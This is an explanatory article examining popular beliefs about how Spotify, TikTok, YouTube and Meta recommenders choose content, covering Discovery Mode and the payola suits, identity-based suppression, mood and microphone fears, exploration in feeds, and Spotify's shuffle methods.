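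(Post B's 15% deserves some suspicion too. Its first 1,000 viewers may have been the author's friends, and strangers might like it less.)

Who liked a post also matters. If a knitting video has 200,000 likes, nearly all from knitters, those likes are little help in predicting whether someone who always scrolls past knitting will stop to watch it.

People see high like counts in their feeds all the time, and they would even without a rule favouring likes. Suppose one post reaches 10 million people and 10,000 other posts reach 1,000 people each. The smaller posts also get 10 million views in total, so half of all views go to one post, which will have a lot of likes. Those likes are largely a result of the post's wide reach, but to users they look like the cause.

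The belief that popularity decides what is shown is therefore partly right. Popularity helps an item become a candidate for recommendation and gives the software more evidence about it, which matters most to newcomers and to listeners with unusual tastes. But it doesn't override a strong prediction that someone will ignore the item.

### How Discovery Mode works

On Spotify, the belief in paid promotion has a definite target. In 2020 the company announced Discovery Mode, a programme in which artists and labels accept lower royalties in exchange for a better chance of being recommended. Spotify's *Discovery Mode* page describes how it works:

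1. The artist's team or label marks a song as a priority.
2. Spotify adds that as a signal to the software that picks songs for certain personalised listening sessions.
3. The signal makes the software more likely to recommend the song but doesn't guarantee it. If listeners don't engage with the song, Spotify takes that into account later.
4. Spotify keeps a commission on the song's streams in those sessions, and nobody pays anything in advance.

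The commission is 30% of royalties, according to Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas Attorney General launches payola investigation*. An artist whose song earns $1,000 a month, $200 of it from sessions where the programme is active, would give up $60 and keep $940 if the song gained no extra streams. Streams in those sessions alone would have to rise by about 43% to make up the $60, since 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.43.

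Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* page names the sessions, and the company's other statements say where the programme is inactive.

| Where a listener hears a song | Can Discovery Mode raise its chances? |
|---|---|
| Spotify Radio | Yes |
| Autoplay, which continues after a playlist or album ends | Yes |
| Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre Mixes | Yes |
| Discover Weekly and DJ | No |
| Playlists made by Spotify's editors | No |

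Spotify requires artists who join Discovery Mode directly to have at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs. Each song must have been out for at least 30 days and had at least 20 streams in these sessions in the past 28 days. So a beginner can't pay to get around the new-song problem, because Discovery Mode only boosts songs that the recommender has already started to play. An artist may also be in the programme without having chosen it. The distributor InterSpace enrols eligible songs unless the artist asks it not to, according to its page *What is Spotify Discovery Mode?*

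### How much the payment changes

Spotify does not publish the strength of the signal, which determines how much it affects what listeners hear. In an invented example, the software scores three songs at 0.50, 0.52 and 0.70 for a listener. If the signal raises the first song's score by a tenth, to 0.55, that song passes the second but not the third, and the listener would hardly notice the change. If the signal doubles the score, the first song beats both, and she would hear a song she likes much less than the third.

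Spotify says that artists get, on average, 50% more saves and 37% more follows in their first month in Discovery Mode, which suggests that the effect is not trivial. These figures come from statistical modelling. Spotify's *Understanding your Discovery Mode performance report* explains that the gain in streams is calculated using a machine-learning model, which estimates how many streams the songs would have had without the programme from data such as their past performance. On the same page, Spotify warns artists that outside trends and other marketing can affect the results. Artists are also likely to enrol songs that are already doing well, which makes it hard for such a model to isolate the effect of enrolling them.

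Evidence from people who use Spotify's Discovery Mode is mixed and thin. Chorus.fm's *How Spotify’s Tool Went From ‘Payola’ Accusations to Widespread Use* quotes Ashley Carman of Bloomberg, who found that it had become a critical part of many marketing plans. But almost everyone Carman spoke to stressed that it won't create new fans or have a lasting impact on its own. In Hypebot's *Is Spotify Discovery Mode worth 30% less royalties?*, one musician reports that enrolling more songs seemed to bring more streams in total, but there was no comparison group.

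*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) presents a mathematical model of one streaming service and two labels. Listeners can choose their own music, which takes effort, or let the service choose in the background. Because the service pays royalties, it gains by playing whichever label costs less. But if the mix strays too far from what listeners like, they choose more of their own music and won't pay as much for a subscription.

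In this model, a royalty discount makes the service favour the cheaper music more, and listeners always have to put in more effort to correct this. A small label that the service would otherwise neglect can gain. But a label that the service already favoured may agree to the discount only because a rival would otherwise take its place, and then only the service profits. The model uses no data about real listeners, so it shows the direction of these effects but not their size. It also assumes there is only one service, so dissatisfied listeners can't switch to a competitor.

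### A folk theory goes to court

In November 2025, Spotify subscriber Genevieve Capolongo sued the company over its recommendations. According to the complaint, *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), she had expected recommendations that reflected her preferences but kept hearing the same major-label tracks. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit* reports that she had long preferred music outside the mainstream but was recommended Drake, Zach Bryan and Justin Bieber. She concluded that Spotify was secretly selling its recommendations and compared this to payola.

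Spotify's spokesperson replied that the suit greatly exaggerated Discovery Mode's influence and was wrong to say that it operates in Discover Weekly or DJ, according to Complete Music Update's *Spotify’s Discovery Mode tricks people into listening to Drake, alleges payola lawsuit* (2025). The spokesperson added that many independent musicians use Discovery Mode too. In another statement, which Rolling Stone India carried, the company called the suit "nonsense" and said that it discloses the programme in the app and on its website. The web page does tell listeners that the programme exists, but it doesn't identify the songs in it, so someone who hears Drake on Autoplay can't tell from the page whether a discount helped put him there.

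Popularity bias could also explain Capolongo's experience, since she describes herself as the kind of listener the algorithms served badly in the Last.fm tests.

On 30 April 2026, Judge John G. Koeltl sent Capolongo's case to arbitration and dismissed the class claims, because she had accepted terms of use that required arbitration and ruled out class actions. The court did not examine what had caused her recommendations or decide whether Spotify had misled anyone.

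A week earlier, on 22 April, the Attorney General of Texas, Ken Paxton, had announced an investigation into Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music over undisclosed payments for promotion. Digital Policy Alert's *Attorney General of Texas investigation into music streaming platforms over alleged payola* (2026) lists the investigation as under deliberation. The US federal ban on such payments, known as payola, covers AM and FM radio but not streaming, according to *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022), but Paxton is relying on Texas law.

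Such cases can also spread the theory behind them. In June 2026, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow invited Spotify users to sign up for claims, telling them they might be entitled to $500 or more (*Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?*, 2026). This gave even people who had never wondered about an odd recommendation an explanation for it and a financial reason to believe that explanation.

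Complete Music Update notes that many independent musicians dislike Discovery Mode mainly because they give up royalties to influence the algorithm, rather than because of its effect on listeners.

### What Spotify's editors choose

Editors at Spotify have compiled playlists by hand since 2013. Discovery Mode doesn't operate on these playlists, so a listener who thinks artists use it to buy a place on one is wrong. But money can influence an editorial playlist without anyone paying for a place on it.

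Pelly (2025), in *The Ghosts in the Machine*, drew on former employees and internal messages to describe a programme called Perfect Fit Content. Spotify arranged to get cheap background music from production companies, which released it under made-up artist names, and a Spotify team worked to get it onto playlists. From 2017, the screen editors used to monitor their playlists showed how much of this music each one contained. By 2023, more than 150 playlists, including "Deep Focus" and "Cocktail Jazz", consisted almost entirely of it. When a new supplier joined, a staff member messaged colleagues asking them to "prioritize adding from these".

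Spotify denies that it encouraged editors to add this music or that it is trying to increase the music's share of streams. When Harper's asked why staff tracked that share across hundreds of playlists, a spokesperson gave only the general answer that Spotify is "data driven in all that we do". But Spotify says that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations, including "the cost of content", which is the motive Pelly describes.

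These arrangements are almost the reverse of what suspicious listeners imagine when they notice famous names and suppose that rich labels have paid. Pelly describes anonymous pianists who get places because they are cheap. Aguiar's figures also count against the idea that the major labels had bought up the new-music playlists. Independent labels' share of Spotify's new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Spotify's own playlists also promoted new independent songs more than those songs' later success warranted, at least compared with playlists run by the major labels. These figures, which predate Discovery Mode, could reflect Spotify testing more unknown music or trying to limit its costs.

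### Do social media companies hold posts back to sell reach?

Social feeds also contain paid posts, which platforms label as advertising. Many people who post suspect that companies hide ordinary posts so that anyone who wants an audience has to pay for one. Some of the Twitter users who protested in 2016 expressed a similar view when they accused the company of a cash grab.

Platforms can hold an item back without deleting it. In October 2026, Spotify removed 75 million tracks as spam or AI-generated "slop" and kept 50 million more out of its recommendations (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). But Spotify did this to get rid of junk, and it didn't offer to lift the restriction for a fee.

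The usual evidence for the belief is that a page's posts reach fewer people than they used to. Reach would fall anyway as accounts publish more. Suppose someone looks at 100 posts a day, and the accounts she follows publish 300. A typical post has a one-in-three chance of reaching her. If those accounts later publish 1,500, the chance falls to one in 15, even if the company does nothing to limit any of them. If every fifth post she sees is an advertisement, only 80 places remain, and the chance falls to about one in 19. Advertising does reduce the reach of unpaid posts, but in this example much less than the growing competition does.

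Nothing the companies have published supports the stronger belief. None of the predictions by Meta or X in the tables above concerns whether the author buys advertising. But neither company publishes everything, so the belief could still be true. X has also openly sold an advantage of this kind, through subscriptions that promise to place the subscriber's replies more prominently.

The belief rests on a plausible motive, but no published evidence shows that feeds rank posts this way. A fair test would compare the unpaid reach of many pairs of similar accounts that publish similar posts, with one account in each pair buying advertisements. If a shop owner pays to promote one post and its audience grows tenfold, that shows the advertisement worked, but not whether buying it changed the reach of the shop's unpaid posts.

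## Do age, gender, mood or overheard conversation decide what is shown?

Advertisers on TikTok can target people by age range or inferred gender, so users might naturally suspect that unpaid videos reach them the same way. The Costa Rican listeners who thought of Spotify as a "buddy" also believed that it averaged the tastes of people like them. Others think that apps sense their feelings or listen through their phones.

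### What the companies say about age and gender

Companies publish lists of the personal details that their recommenders use. Only Spotify's includes age, and none includes gender.

| Service | Personal details on the list | Age or gender? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Language, device, general location, age | Age only |
| TikTok, For You page | Language, country, device | Neither |
| YouTube | Language, location, time of day | Neither |
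| Meta, Facebook Feed | Language, location, device, time of day | Neither |

Spotify does not explain how a listener's age affects its recommendations. Its examples are about other details, such as the device: someone who plays classical music on a computer then gets similar music on the home page there. The list also leaves out education, although some listeners in Ridley's study may have had it in mind.

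Spotify asks for gender when people sign up, and it records the university of anyone on a student plan. Spotify's *Privacy Policy* (2026) puts both in a category called "User Data", which the company may use to provide its service, including recommendations. But the same entry covers street addresses and payment details, so it looks like a broad legal permission and doesn't show whether the recommender uses gender.

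Age and gender can affect which advertisements people see. In a notice for Californians, Spotify lists both among the data it shares for tailored advertising. TikTok (2023) tells users that advertisers may have selected them by age range, "inferred gender information" and inferred interests. The only user details it lists for the For You page are language, country and device, and it gives these a lower weight. A woman who sees an advertisement for a product aimed at women her age may therefore be right that her age and gender were the reason, but wrong to assume that they also explain the next video she is shown.

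Meta's list for Facebook is the most detailed, and includes the phone's battery level and signal strength. Meta says the categories on it cover the vast majority of the signals that rank posts from friends, groups and followed pages. Age and gender aren't listed, but Meta could still use them, because the entries within each category are only examples. Meta also uses "an embedding to represent the viewer" for another of its predictions. This embedding is a list of numbers that software calculates to summarise a person. Meta doesn't say what goes into these numbers, and they could reflect a user's gender without containing a field for it.

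Meta uses location in some of its predictions. It estimates how far someone is from a venue to predict whether she will respond to an invitation. It also looks at how long viewers from her country spent on an Instagram reel to predict whether she will comment on it. People who think their feed reflects a group they belong to are right in the second case, where the group is their country.

Brown writes that the ranking software on social media typically uses age and gender to identify similar users, although past behaviour counts for more. Brown is describing the industry in general and doesn't name the platforms that do this. The companies' lists are incomplete, so the claim could be true of some platforms.

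### How a feed can look sorted by gender

A recommender can show men and women different things without any record of their gender. Suppose an app has 500 women and 500 men as users but doesn't record which are which, and 40% of the women and 10% of the men regularly finish make-up tutorials. If the app offers a new hairstyling video to everyone who regularly finishes those tutorials, the video goes to 200 women and 50 men.

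| | Get the hairstyling video | Do not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 300 |
| Men | 50 | 450 |

Of the 250 people who get the video, 80% are women. That share rises if the app looks at more habits. Suppose it picks out people with three habits, each as common among women and men as the first, and that within each gender, having one habit doesn't change the chance of having another. It would then find, on average, about 32 women (500 × 0.4³) and 0.5 men (500 × 0.1³), so about 98% of the group would be women. The actual effect would be smaller because real habits overlap. For example, people who watch make-up tutorials often watch hairstyling videos too.

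The same thing can happen with age or race when different groups tend to watch or play different things. A woman in the example who compared her feed with her brother's could easily conclude that the app sorts people by gender. She would need to know about the 300 women who didn't get the video and the 50 men who did to see that it sorts them by what they watch. Her theory would also lead her to change the gender on her profile, which would do nothing, although skipping the tutorials might change her feed.

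The published descriptions show that platforms do group people by behaviour. YouTube compares each person's viewing habits with similar ones to find other videos they may want to watch. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, Instagram's Explore page gathers up to 1,500 photos and videos, partly by collaborative filtering, and then narrows them to 100 for the final ranking. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, Facebook may show reels from accounts similar to those a user has followed. For example, a user who follows three accounts popular with young fathers will probably be shown another one.

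### What Facebook users found in their profiles

Platforms also turn behaviour into explicit labels, at least for advertisers. For *Making sense of algorithmic profiling* (2021), Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues asked 292 Facebook users in the United States in late 2019 to open two lists in their settings showing the interests and categories that Facebook had inferred about them. Reaching the lists took at least seven steps from the home screen. Only 21% had looked at the first list before, and 13% at the second.

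Nearly half (47.6%) thought the categories described them accurately, and 27.7% thought they didn't. One white woman was amused that Facebook seemed to classify her as a Black man. Facebook listed motherhood and cats among another participant's interests, but they had no children and hated cats. Some people had assumed that Facebook knew everything about them and were surprised by how crude the lists were. Büchi and colleagues call this "algorithmic disillusionment". People tended to be more concerned when an inference was right.

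Most participants explained their profiles by what they had done online, such as their likes, searches and purchases. Only ten mentioned algorithms. One participant guessed that Facebook had worked out their politics from their age group, the liberal city they lived in and the posts of people they had gone to school with. Another hoped that a travel category came from their wife's tag in a post and not from a record of where they had gone online.

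These lists were for advertising, so they don't show that Facebook used the same labels to rank posts. Büchi and colleagues also suspect that Facebook showed people only the entries it considered presentable. The errors still show why it is risky to assume that a platform has correctly identified anyone's gender or race.

### The identity strainer

The idea that a platform sorts users by identity is more serious for people who post videos, because it could mean that few people ever see their work. Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States and found a belief that the researchers call the identity strainer theory. In this theory, TikTok works like a kitchen strainer, letting some people's videos through and holding others back. Users believed that it held back videos because of the creator's race or ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ+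 identity, or support for political and social justice groups. The researchers describe people whose videos get through as having "algorithmic privilege".

Other studies have found that users can feel both recognised and stereotyped. *We're not all construction workers* (2024), which draws on 19 interviews and 59 survey responses, describes how the For You page gives Latino users in the United States a space for a shared identity while also narrowing that identity. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (2025), which draws on the experiences of ten Black femme creators on TikTok, concludes that the platform places such creators into controlling narratives.

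Collaborative filtering could produce this kind of compression without any record of ethnicity. If the software has grouped people who watch Latino comedians, it will tend to offer each of them the videos most of the others finish. A member with different interests gets the majority's videos until she has watched enough of something else. She may well experience this popularity bias within the group as a stereotype.

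The claim that TikTok suppresses people is harder to test, but there is some strong evidence for it. Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) recount in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* that in 2019 the German news site Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring marginalised people, including disabled people. Later reporting suggested that the practice had continued. Users who blamed the recommender were right that videos were being held back, but human moderators were responsible. TikTok users often don't distinguish the recommender from the platform's moderation systems and call both "the algorithm".

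Ungless and colleagues then surveyed 627 TikTok users in the United Kingdom who had posted at least one video. Overall, 12.8% said that TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14.1% believed that it had suppressed something, meaning that the video stayed up but reached few people. The results by ethnic group were as follows:

| Ethnic group | Respondents | Reported removal | Reported suppression |
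|---|---|---|---|
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20% |
| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Black and white respondents reported removals at about the same rate, but Black respondents were more likely to believe that TikTok had suppressed their videos. TikTok may actually limit the reach of Black creators without deleting their work. Or the difference may arise because people can see that a video has been removed but have to infer suppression, usually from low view counts. Most people who post normally get few views, so someone who expects unfair treatment can easily find apparent evidence of it. Only nine Black respondents reported suppression, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

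The clearest sign of unequal treatment was among disabled people, who were more likely than others to report both removal and suppression, even when the researchers compared only people who had posted about controversial topics. The results for gender and sexuality were less consistent. Bisexual respondents reported removals much more often than gay respondents (22.2% against 4.5%). In the researchers' statistical model, straight men had about twice the odds of straight women of reporting a removal. Men were also more likely to have posted things that some people might find offensive (30.1% against 11.7% of women), which accounted for their higher rate of removals of such material. Together, the identity factors explained only about 5% or 6% of the differences between people.

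Respondents' beliefs about suppression did not always come from their own experience. Nonbinary people were more likely than men to think that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, but were not significantly more likely to report that it had happened to them. They may have heard about it from others, or based this belief on how people treat them elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that using the word "censorship" in the survey may have influenced the answers.

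An earlier survey of several platforms by Haimson and colleagues, which Ungless and colleagues review, found that conservative, Black and trans users all reported having many posts removed. The conservatives' removed posts had typically broken rules on hate speech or misinformation, while those of Black and trans users were often about their own experiences and followed the rules. All three groups could believe that the platform was against them, but the evidence supports that belief much better for Black and trans users.

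Suppression can also happen without anyone at the company intending it. Respondents thought the most likely reason for removing an innocent post was that other users had reported it, and some groups do organise campaigns to report LGBTQ+ creators and sex workers. Ungless and colleagues also point out that a recommender may learn to show LGBTQ+ creators less often because similar videos have drawn hostile reactions.

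An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose an app scores each video by doubling the chance that a viewer finishes it, then subtracting 20 times the chance that she taps "Not interested". Two dancers post equally good videos, and 40% of viewers finish each one. For the first dancer, 0.5% of viewers tap "Not interested". The second dancer uses a wheelchair, and 3% tap it because they don't want to see a disabled person.

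- First dancer: 2 × 0.40 − 20 × 0.005 = 0.70
- Second dancer: 2 × 0.40 − 20 × 0.03 = 0.20

The software has no information about disability, but it has lowered the score for everyone because of a few viewers' prejudice. An app that could predict which viewers were likely to object would lower the score only for them. An app has the least evidence for that prediction when a creator is new, which is also when a bad score does the most harm.

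### Does Spotify sense moods?

About a third of Ridley's listeners thought their feelings affected what Spotify recommended. Spotify does not list emotions among its main inputs, but it has given people reasons to wonder whether it uses them.

In 2021 Spotify received a patent on using audio input to collect data about a user's emotional state, gender, age, accent and surroundings. The company told the music magazine Pitchfork that it had never used the technology in any product and had "no plans to do so", according to *How much of your personal data does Spotify collect?* by the Australian consumer group CHOICE. When CHOICE later asked whether Spotify was using the patent, which was still active, the company declined to comment. Companies patent many things they never build, so the patent shows that Spotify considered detecting emotions but doesn't show that it does so.

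The digital rights group Access Now wrote to Spotify to object. It doubted that software can recognise emotions at all, and argued that if it could, Spotify would have an incentive to manipulate people's feelings to keep them listening, for example by exploiting a person's depression. It also argued that nobody can infer gender without discriminating.

Spotify also offers "mood mixes" for listeners to choose from. Making a playlist of sad songs requires classifying the songs but does not require classifying the listener, because she chooses the mood herself.

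A recommender can also seem to detect a mood when it is only responding to recent listening. Suppose one in ten of the songs a listener plays is slow, and one evening she plays five slow songs in a row. If she were choosing songs independently, this would happen only once in 100,000 sets of five, so software could detect the change and offer her more slow songs. The recommendations would be the same whether she was heartbroken, tired or trying to get a baby to sleep. But she would take them as sympathy if she was heartbroken, or think Spotify had worked out what she needed for bedtime if she was with the baby.

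Time of day could have a similar effect. If someone plays quiet music every night, software can recommend quiet music at night using only the time and her listening history.

### Phones that seem to listen

The belief that apps eavesdrop is mostly about advertisements, though some people extend it to their feeds. One participant in Büchi and colleagues' study was sure that Facebook listened through its Messenger app. This person described "NUMEROUS times" when they had talked with their husband about an article or book and then seen an advertisement for it.

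Spotify faced a similar suspicion in August 2015, when it announced that it would ask for access to users' microphones, photos, contacts and location. Fortune (2015) reported that people panicked, although the company said it would use them only with permission and wanted the microphone for voice commands. Many people, including the game developer Markus Persson, felt that Spotify had gone too far.

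Facebook said in 2016 that it does not use the phone's microphone to choose advertisements or posts. In 2018, computer scientists at Northeastern University tested the wider belief that apps secretly listen to people by running more than 17,000 Android apps and monitoring what they sent out. They found no app that secretly recorded sound and sent it away, though a few sent recordings of the phone's screen to other companies. However, a program operated the apps instead of a person, and the researchers could have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone before sending it. The results therefore make widespread secret recording unlikely but don't rule it out in every app.

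Büchi and colleagues think such advertisements most probably appear because Facebook combines its own data with data from other sources. This fits their participant's story, since anyone who reads an article online or looks up a book before talking about it has already left a record. The husband might also have searched for the book afterwards. TikTok tells users that advertisers may target them based on what they do both on and off TikTok. Spotify's privacy policy gives the example of an advertising partner suggesting that a listener might enjoy cooking, which could lead to her getting advertisements for blenders. If she had talked about blenders that morning, she might well think Spotify had heard her.

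Coincidence also plays a part. Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, and each has a one-in-2,000 chance of matching something she talked about that day. She will see a match about once every 20 days even if no one is listening. Among a million such people, there will be about 50,000 matches a day. People remember the matches and tell their friends about them, but rarely mention the advertisements that don't match.

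### Talking to the app's own assistant

Apps do collect speech when people deliberately talk to them. Spotify keeps audio recordings of listeners who use its voice features, and under its privacy policy it may use this data to provide the service, including recommendations. According to Spotify's *GDPR Article 15 Information*, listeners can download their voice data and a file of the inferences Spotify has made about them. Anyone who has never used a voice feature should find no voice file in the download. Listeners can therefore partly check whether the app eavesdrops on them, though they have to rely on Spotify's own account of what it holds.

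Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use what people in most countries type or say to its AI assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. Someone who chats with the assistant about hiking, for instance, might see posts from hiking groups and advertisements for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics to choose advertisements.

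A user who sees hiking posts after a conversation about hiking may therefore be right that the conversation caused them, if she had it with Meta AI. This explanation doesn't cover a conversation with a friend, but the two are easy to confuse, especially for people who speak to the assistant aloud. The system cards that Meta updated in June 2026 for Facebook's feeds and Instagram's Explore page don't mention chats with Meta AI, but they list only some of the signals, so they don't show how much the chats count.

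Spotify's policy also counts the prompts listeners type into its AI features as usage data, along with their searches and listening history. A listener who asks Spotify's playlist builder for songs to get over a breakup has told the company how she feels, so it doesn't need to infer her mood. The policy allows Spotify to use that prompt to personalise her recommendations, but doesn't specify whether it will affect what she hears the following week.

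## Is any of the selection random?

Some of the Facebook users in Eslami and colleagues' study thought that Facebook might pick their friends' posts at random, but feeds involve much less chance than they supposed. People who use shuffle in a music app often don't believe the company when it says the order is random, though it is much more random than they think.

### Showing items in order to learn about them

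A recommender that always showed the items with the best predictions would learn very little about the others. McInerney, Lacker and colleagues (2018), in *Explore, Exploit, and Explain*, a talk about Spotify's Home page, illustrate the problem with two equally good items, each of which would get a click from one viewer in ten. If a service shows each item ten times, the two will get the same number of clicks only 31.3% of the time. Otherwise one looks better purely by luck. Each item also has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting no clicks. If the software then stopped showing that item, it would never collect the evidence to correct the mistake.

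Exploration reduces this problem. With an exploration rate of 5%, one slot in 20 goes to an item whose appeal is uncertain, and the other 19 go to the items with the best predictions. Someone who scrolls through 200 videos would see about ten exploratory ones.

The simplest way to fill that slot is a method engineers call epsilon-greedy, which occasionally picks at random. With 100 candidates, for example, the software might show the one with the best prediction 95% of the time and pick from all 100 with equal chances the other 5%. The best candidate would then appear 95.05% of the time, since it can also be picked at random, and each of the others 0.05% of the time. A feed made only of random picks would give researchers the cleanest data, much as random assignment does in a medical trial. But as McInerney and colleagues put it, "we don't want to just recommend random stuff all the time".

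Software can also explore without choosing at random, by adding a bonus to items it has little evidence about. Suppose a new song scores 0.50 for a listener and a familiar one scores 0.55. A 20% bonus raises the new song's score to 0.60, which puts it first. The listener may find the choice odd, but it isn't random, because the same calculation for someone with the same history would produce the same song.

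Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Loop*, tested a bonus of this kind on the YouTube Music home page for two weeks. Engagement with day-old releases rose by 7.75%, and overall engagement with the page did not change measurably. The bonus may have caused only part of this increase. When the researchers added the component that estimates uncertainty but did not use its estimates to rank anything, engagement with day-old releases still rose by 5.32%, which they could not fully explain.

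They also tried a cruder bonus for anything released recently. New releases appeared more often for a few days, but many people didn't click on them. Other parts of the system reacted to the lack of clicks, and the advantage disappeared. Because the software keeps learning from the results, exploration is harder to add to a feed than the one-slot-in-20 example suggests.

### What Spotify has published about its Home page

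The 2018 talk described Bart, a system that chose what to show on Spotify's Home page. The page consists of rows called shelves, each with a heading that explains its recommendations. Bart chose items and shelves together, balancing ones the listener would probably play against others it had less evidence about. It based its predictions on the listener's region, age group and recent listening, the time of day, and other information. Bart explored only among candidates that other software had already selected, not the whole catalogue.

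*Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer system, which Spotify had put into use by March 2025, that decides how much of the Home page should be music and how much podcasts. It takes into account that the same person may want podcasts at one time of day and music at another. In 1.5% of cases, it tries a mix other than the one it predicts will do best. Someone who opened a fresh Home page five times a day would see one of these other mixes about once every two weeks.

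Even then, some mixes are more likely to be drawn than others. Feijer and colleagues first tried giving every mix an equal chance, but this often produced pages too far from what people wanted. Drawing mixes close to each listener's usual one worked better. A person who spends a quarter of her listening time on podcasts might occasionally get a page with a few more or fewer podcasts than usual, but rarely one with only podcasts.

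Other software chooses the shows themselves. *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a model that nominates podcast episodes for the Home page. The usual ranking software then scores them along with everything else. In a three-week test, streams of shows that were new to listeners and outside their habits rose by 14.3%. A podcast recommended this way has passed two rounds of prediction, although the listener sees only an unfamiliar show.

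### Videos that seem to come from nowhere

TikTok tells users that they will sometimes see a video that doesn't match their interests or have many likes, and calls this "important and intentional". It says such videos help people find new subjects and creators, and help the company learn what is popular with a wider range of viewers.

TikTok doesn't say that it chooses videos at random, though that description could fit a random draw. In its longer account, it says it builds the feed from the videos with the highest predicted scores and replaces some if too many are alike, for example because they use the same sound. If a cooking fan gets a kayaking video after five pasta recipes, the software may have dropped a sixth recipe to make room for it.

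In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) analysed records of 9.2 million video views donated by 347 TikTok users. They counted a video as personalised if they could link it to the user's earlier behaviour, for instance by a hashtag it shared with a video the user had liked. By this test, 30% to 50% of the first thousand videos TikTok showed users were personalised.

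The researchers labelled all the other videos exploration, which included anything they could not link to the user's past. Suppose TikTok shows someone a pottery video because people with similar habits watched it to the end. If the video shares no hashtag with anything she has liked, it could count as exploration, although collaborative filtering chose it. So the share of truly exploratory videos is probably lower than the 50% to 70% the figures seem to imply.

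The share of videos that match an account's interests may also have changed. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found a share at the lower end of that range, or well below it for accounts that followed creators. The researchers suggest that TikTok may now explore more with new users. But *When 'For You' Isn't For You* found that what test accounts had watched changed what TikTok showed them, which would not happen in a pure lottery.

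Companies could make some of these choices look less arbitrary by explaining them. In *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added short written reasons to recommendations of unfamiliar artists on YouTube Music. Listeners explored more, but the researchers credit both the explanations and a new way of choosing the artists, so the effect of the explanations alone is unclear.

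Some recommendations are openly based partly on chance. The French streaming service Deezer has a row of new albums that begins with a few releases it considers unmissable. Briand et al. (2024) explain in *Let's Get It Started* that the rest of the row is partly random, so a listener can see different albums each time she refreshes the page. The selection still favours albums the software expects her to like.

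Companies also use chance to test new versions of their software. According to Spotify's *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation*, the company assigns users to different versions at random to see which does best on average. Two friends with the same taste might therefore get different Home pages because they were unknowingly assigned different versions, though the songs on each page still depend on predictions.

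### Nine pairs in a hundred songs

Unlike a feed, shuffle only puts a playlist the listener has chosen in order. Until 2014, Spotify used the Fisher-Yates shuffle, a standard method that makes every possible order equally likely. Spotify's *How to shuffle songs?* (2014) describes how users still asked, "Why isn't your shuffling random?", and the company replied that it was. When its engineers read the comments more carefully, they saw that some people didn't want to hear the same artist two or three times within a short period.

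A random order produces a lot of these repeats. Take a playlist of 100 songs, ten by each of ten artists. It has 99 pairs of neighbouring songs. Whatever the first song in a pair is, nine of the other 99 songs are by the same artist, so the chance that the next one is too is 9/99, or one in 11. The expected number of same-artist pairs is therefore:

99 × 9/99 = 9

In a random shuffle of 100 songs, ten each by ten artists, someone who stops after 20 songs can expect to hear one or two back-to-back pairs by the same artist. Three songs in a row by one artist will come up about three times in every four shuffles, on average (98 × 9/99 × 8/98 ≈ 0.73 per shuffle). When people ask for a random order, many probably have in mind one that never plays the same artist twice in a row, but fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would produce that.

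Spotify therefore made shuffle less random. Mattias Petter Johansson, a Spotify developer, explained in a post that The Independent quoted that "to humans, truly random does not feel random". The new method spread each artist's songs roughly evenly along the playlist. Four songs by the White Stripes, for example, would come about a quarter of the playlist apart, with each gap varying at random between about 20% and 30% so that the order didn't look too regular. In the playlist of ten artists, each artist's songs would come about ten places apart.

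Spotify's *Shuffle* (2025) says that shuffle had been purely random for the previous five years, but doesn't explain why the company dropped the earlier change. Listeners were complaining again, this time that certain songs or artists kept coming up while others rarely seemed to play.

Spotify responded with Fewer Repeats, which Android Authority (2025) reported on 13 November as the new default. The software creates several random orders of the playlist and takes points off each one for songs the listener heard recently. It takes off more if she heard a song very recently or if the song comes early in the order. Then it plays the order with the most points left.

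Suppose a listener has heard five of her 100 songs this morning. If the software shuffles the songs once, there is about a 42% chance that at least one of those five will be among the first ten. If it makes five random orders and, whenever it can, picks one that keeps those songs out of the first ten, the chance falls to about 1% (0.42⁵). Spotify doesn't say how many orders it makes, and its scoring is more gradual than this.

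The current choices on Spotify are as follows:

| Mode | What it does |
|---|---|
| Default shuffle (Fewer Repeats) | Randomises the songs but makes recently played ones less likely to repeat |
| Standard shuffle | Plays the songs in a completely random order |
| Smart Shuffle | Adds recommended songs to the listening session |

Premium subscribers can select Standard shuffle in their settings, though Spotify warns that more randomness can mean hearing the same tracks more often. The default shuffle now does favour some songs over others, as some listeners suspect, because it holds back those they have just heard. But it doesn't space out artists, so the ten-artist playlist would still have about nine same-artist pairs. Spotify says it is experimenting with artist diversity.

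### Why random orders look rigged

Spotify's engineers blamed the complaints of 2014 on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that past results of a random process affect the next one. After several songs by one artist, people expect a different artist next. The fallacy explains why people doubt that the order is random, but a listener who understands probability may still not want to hear the same band three times in a row.

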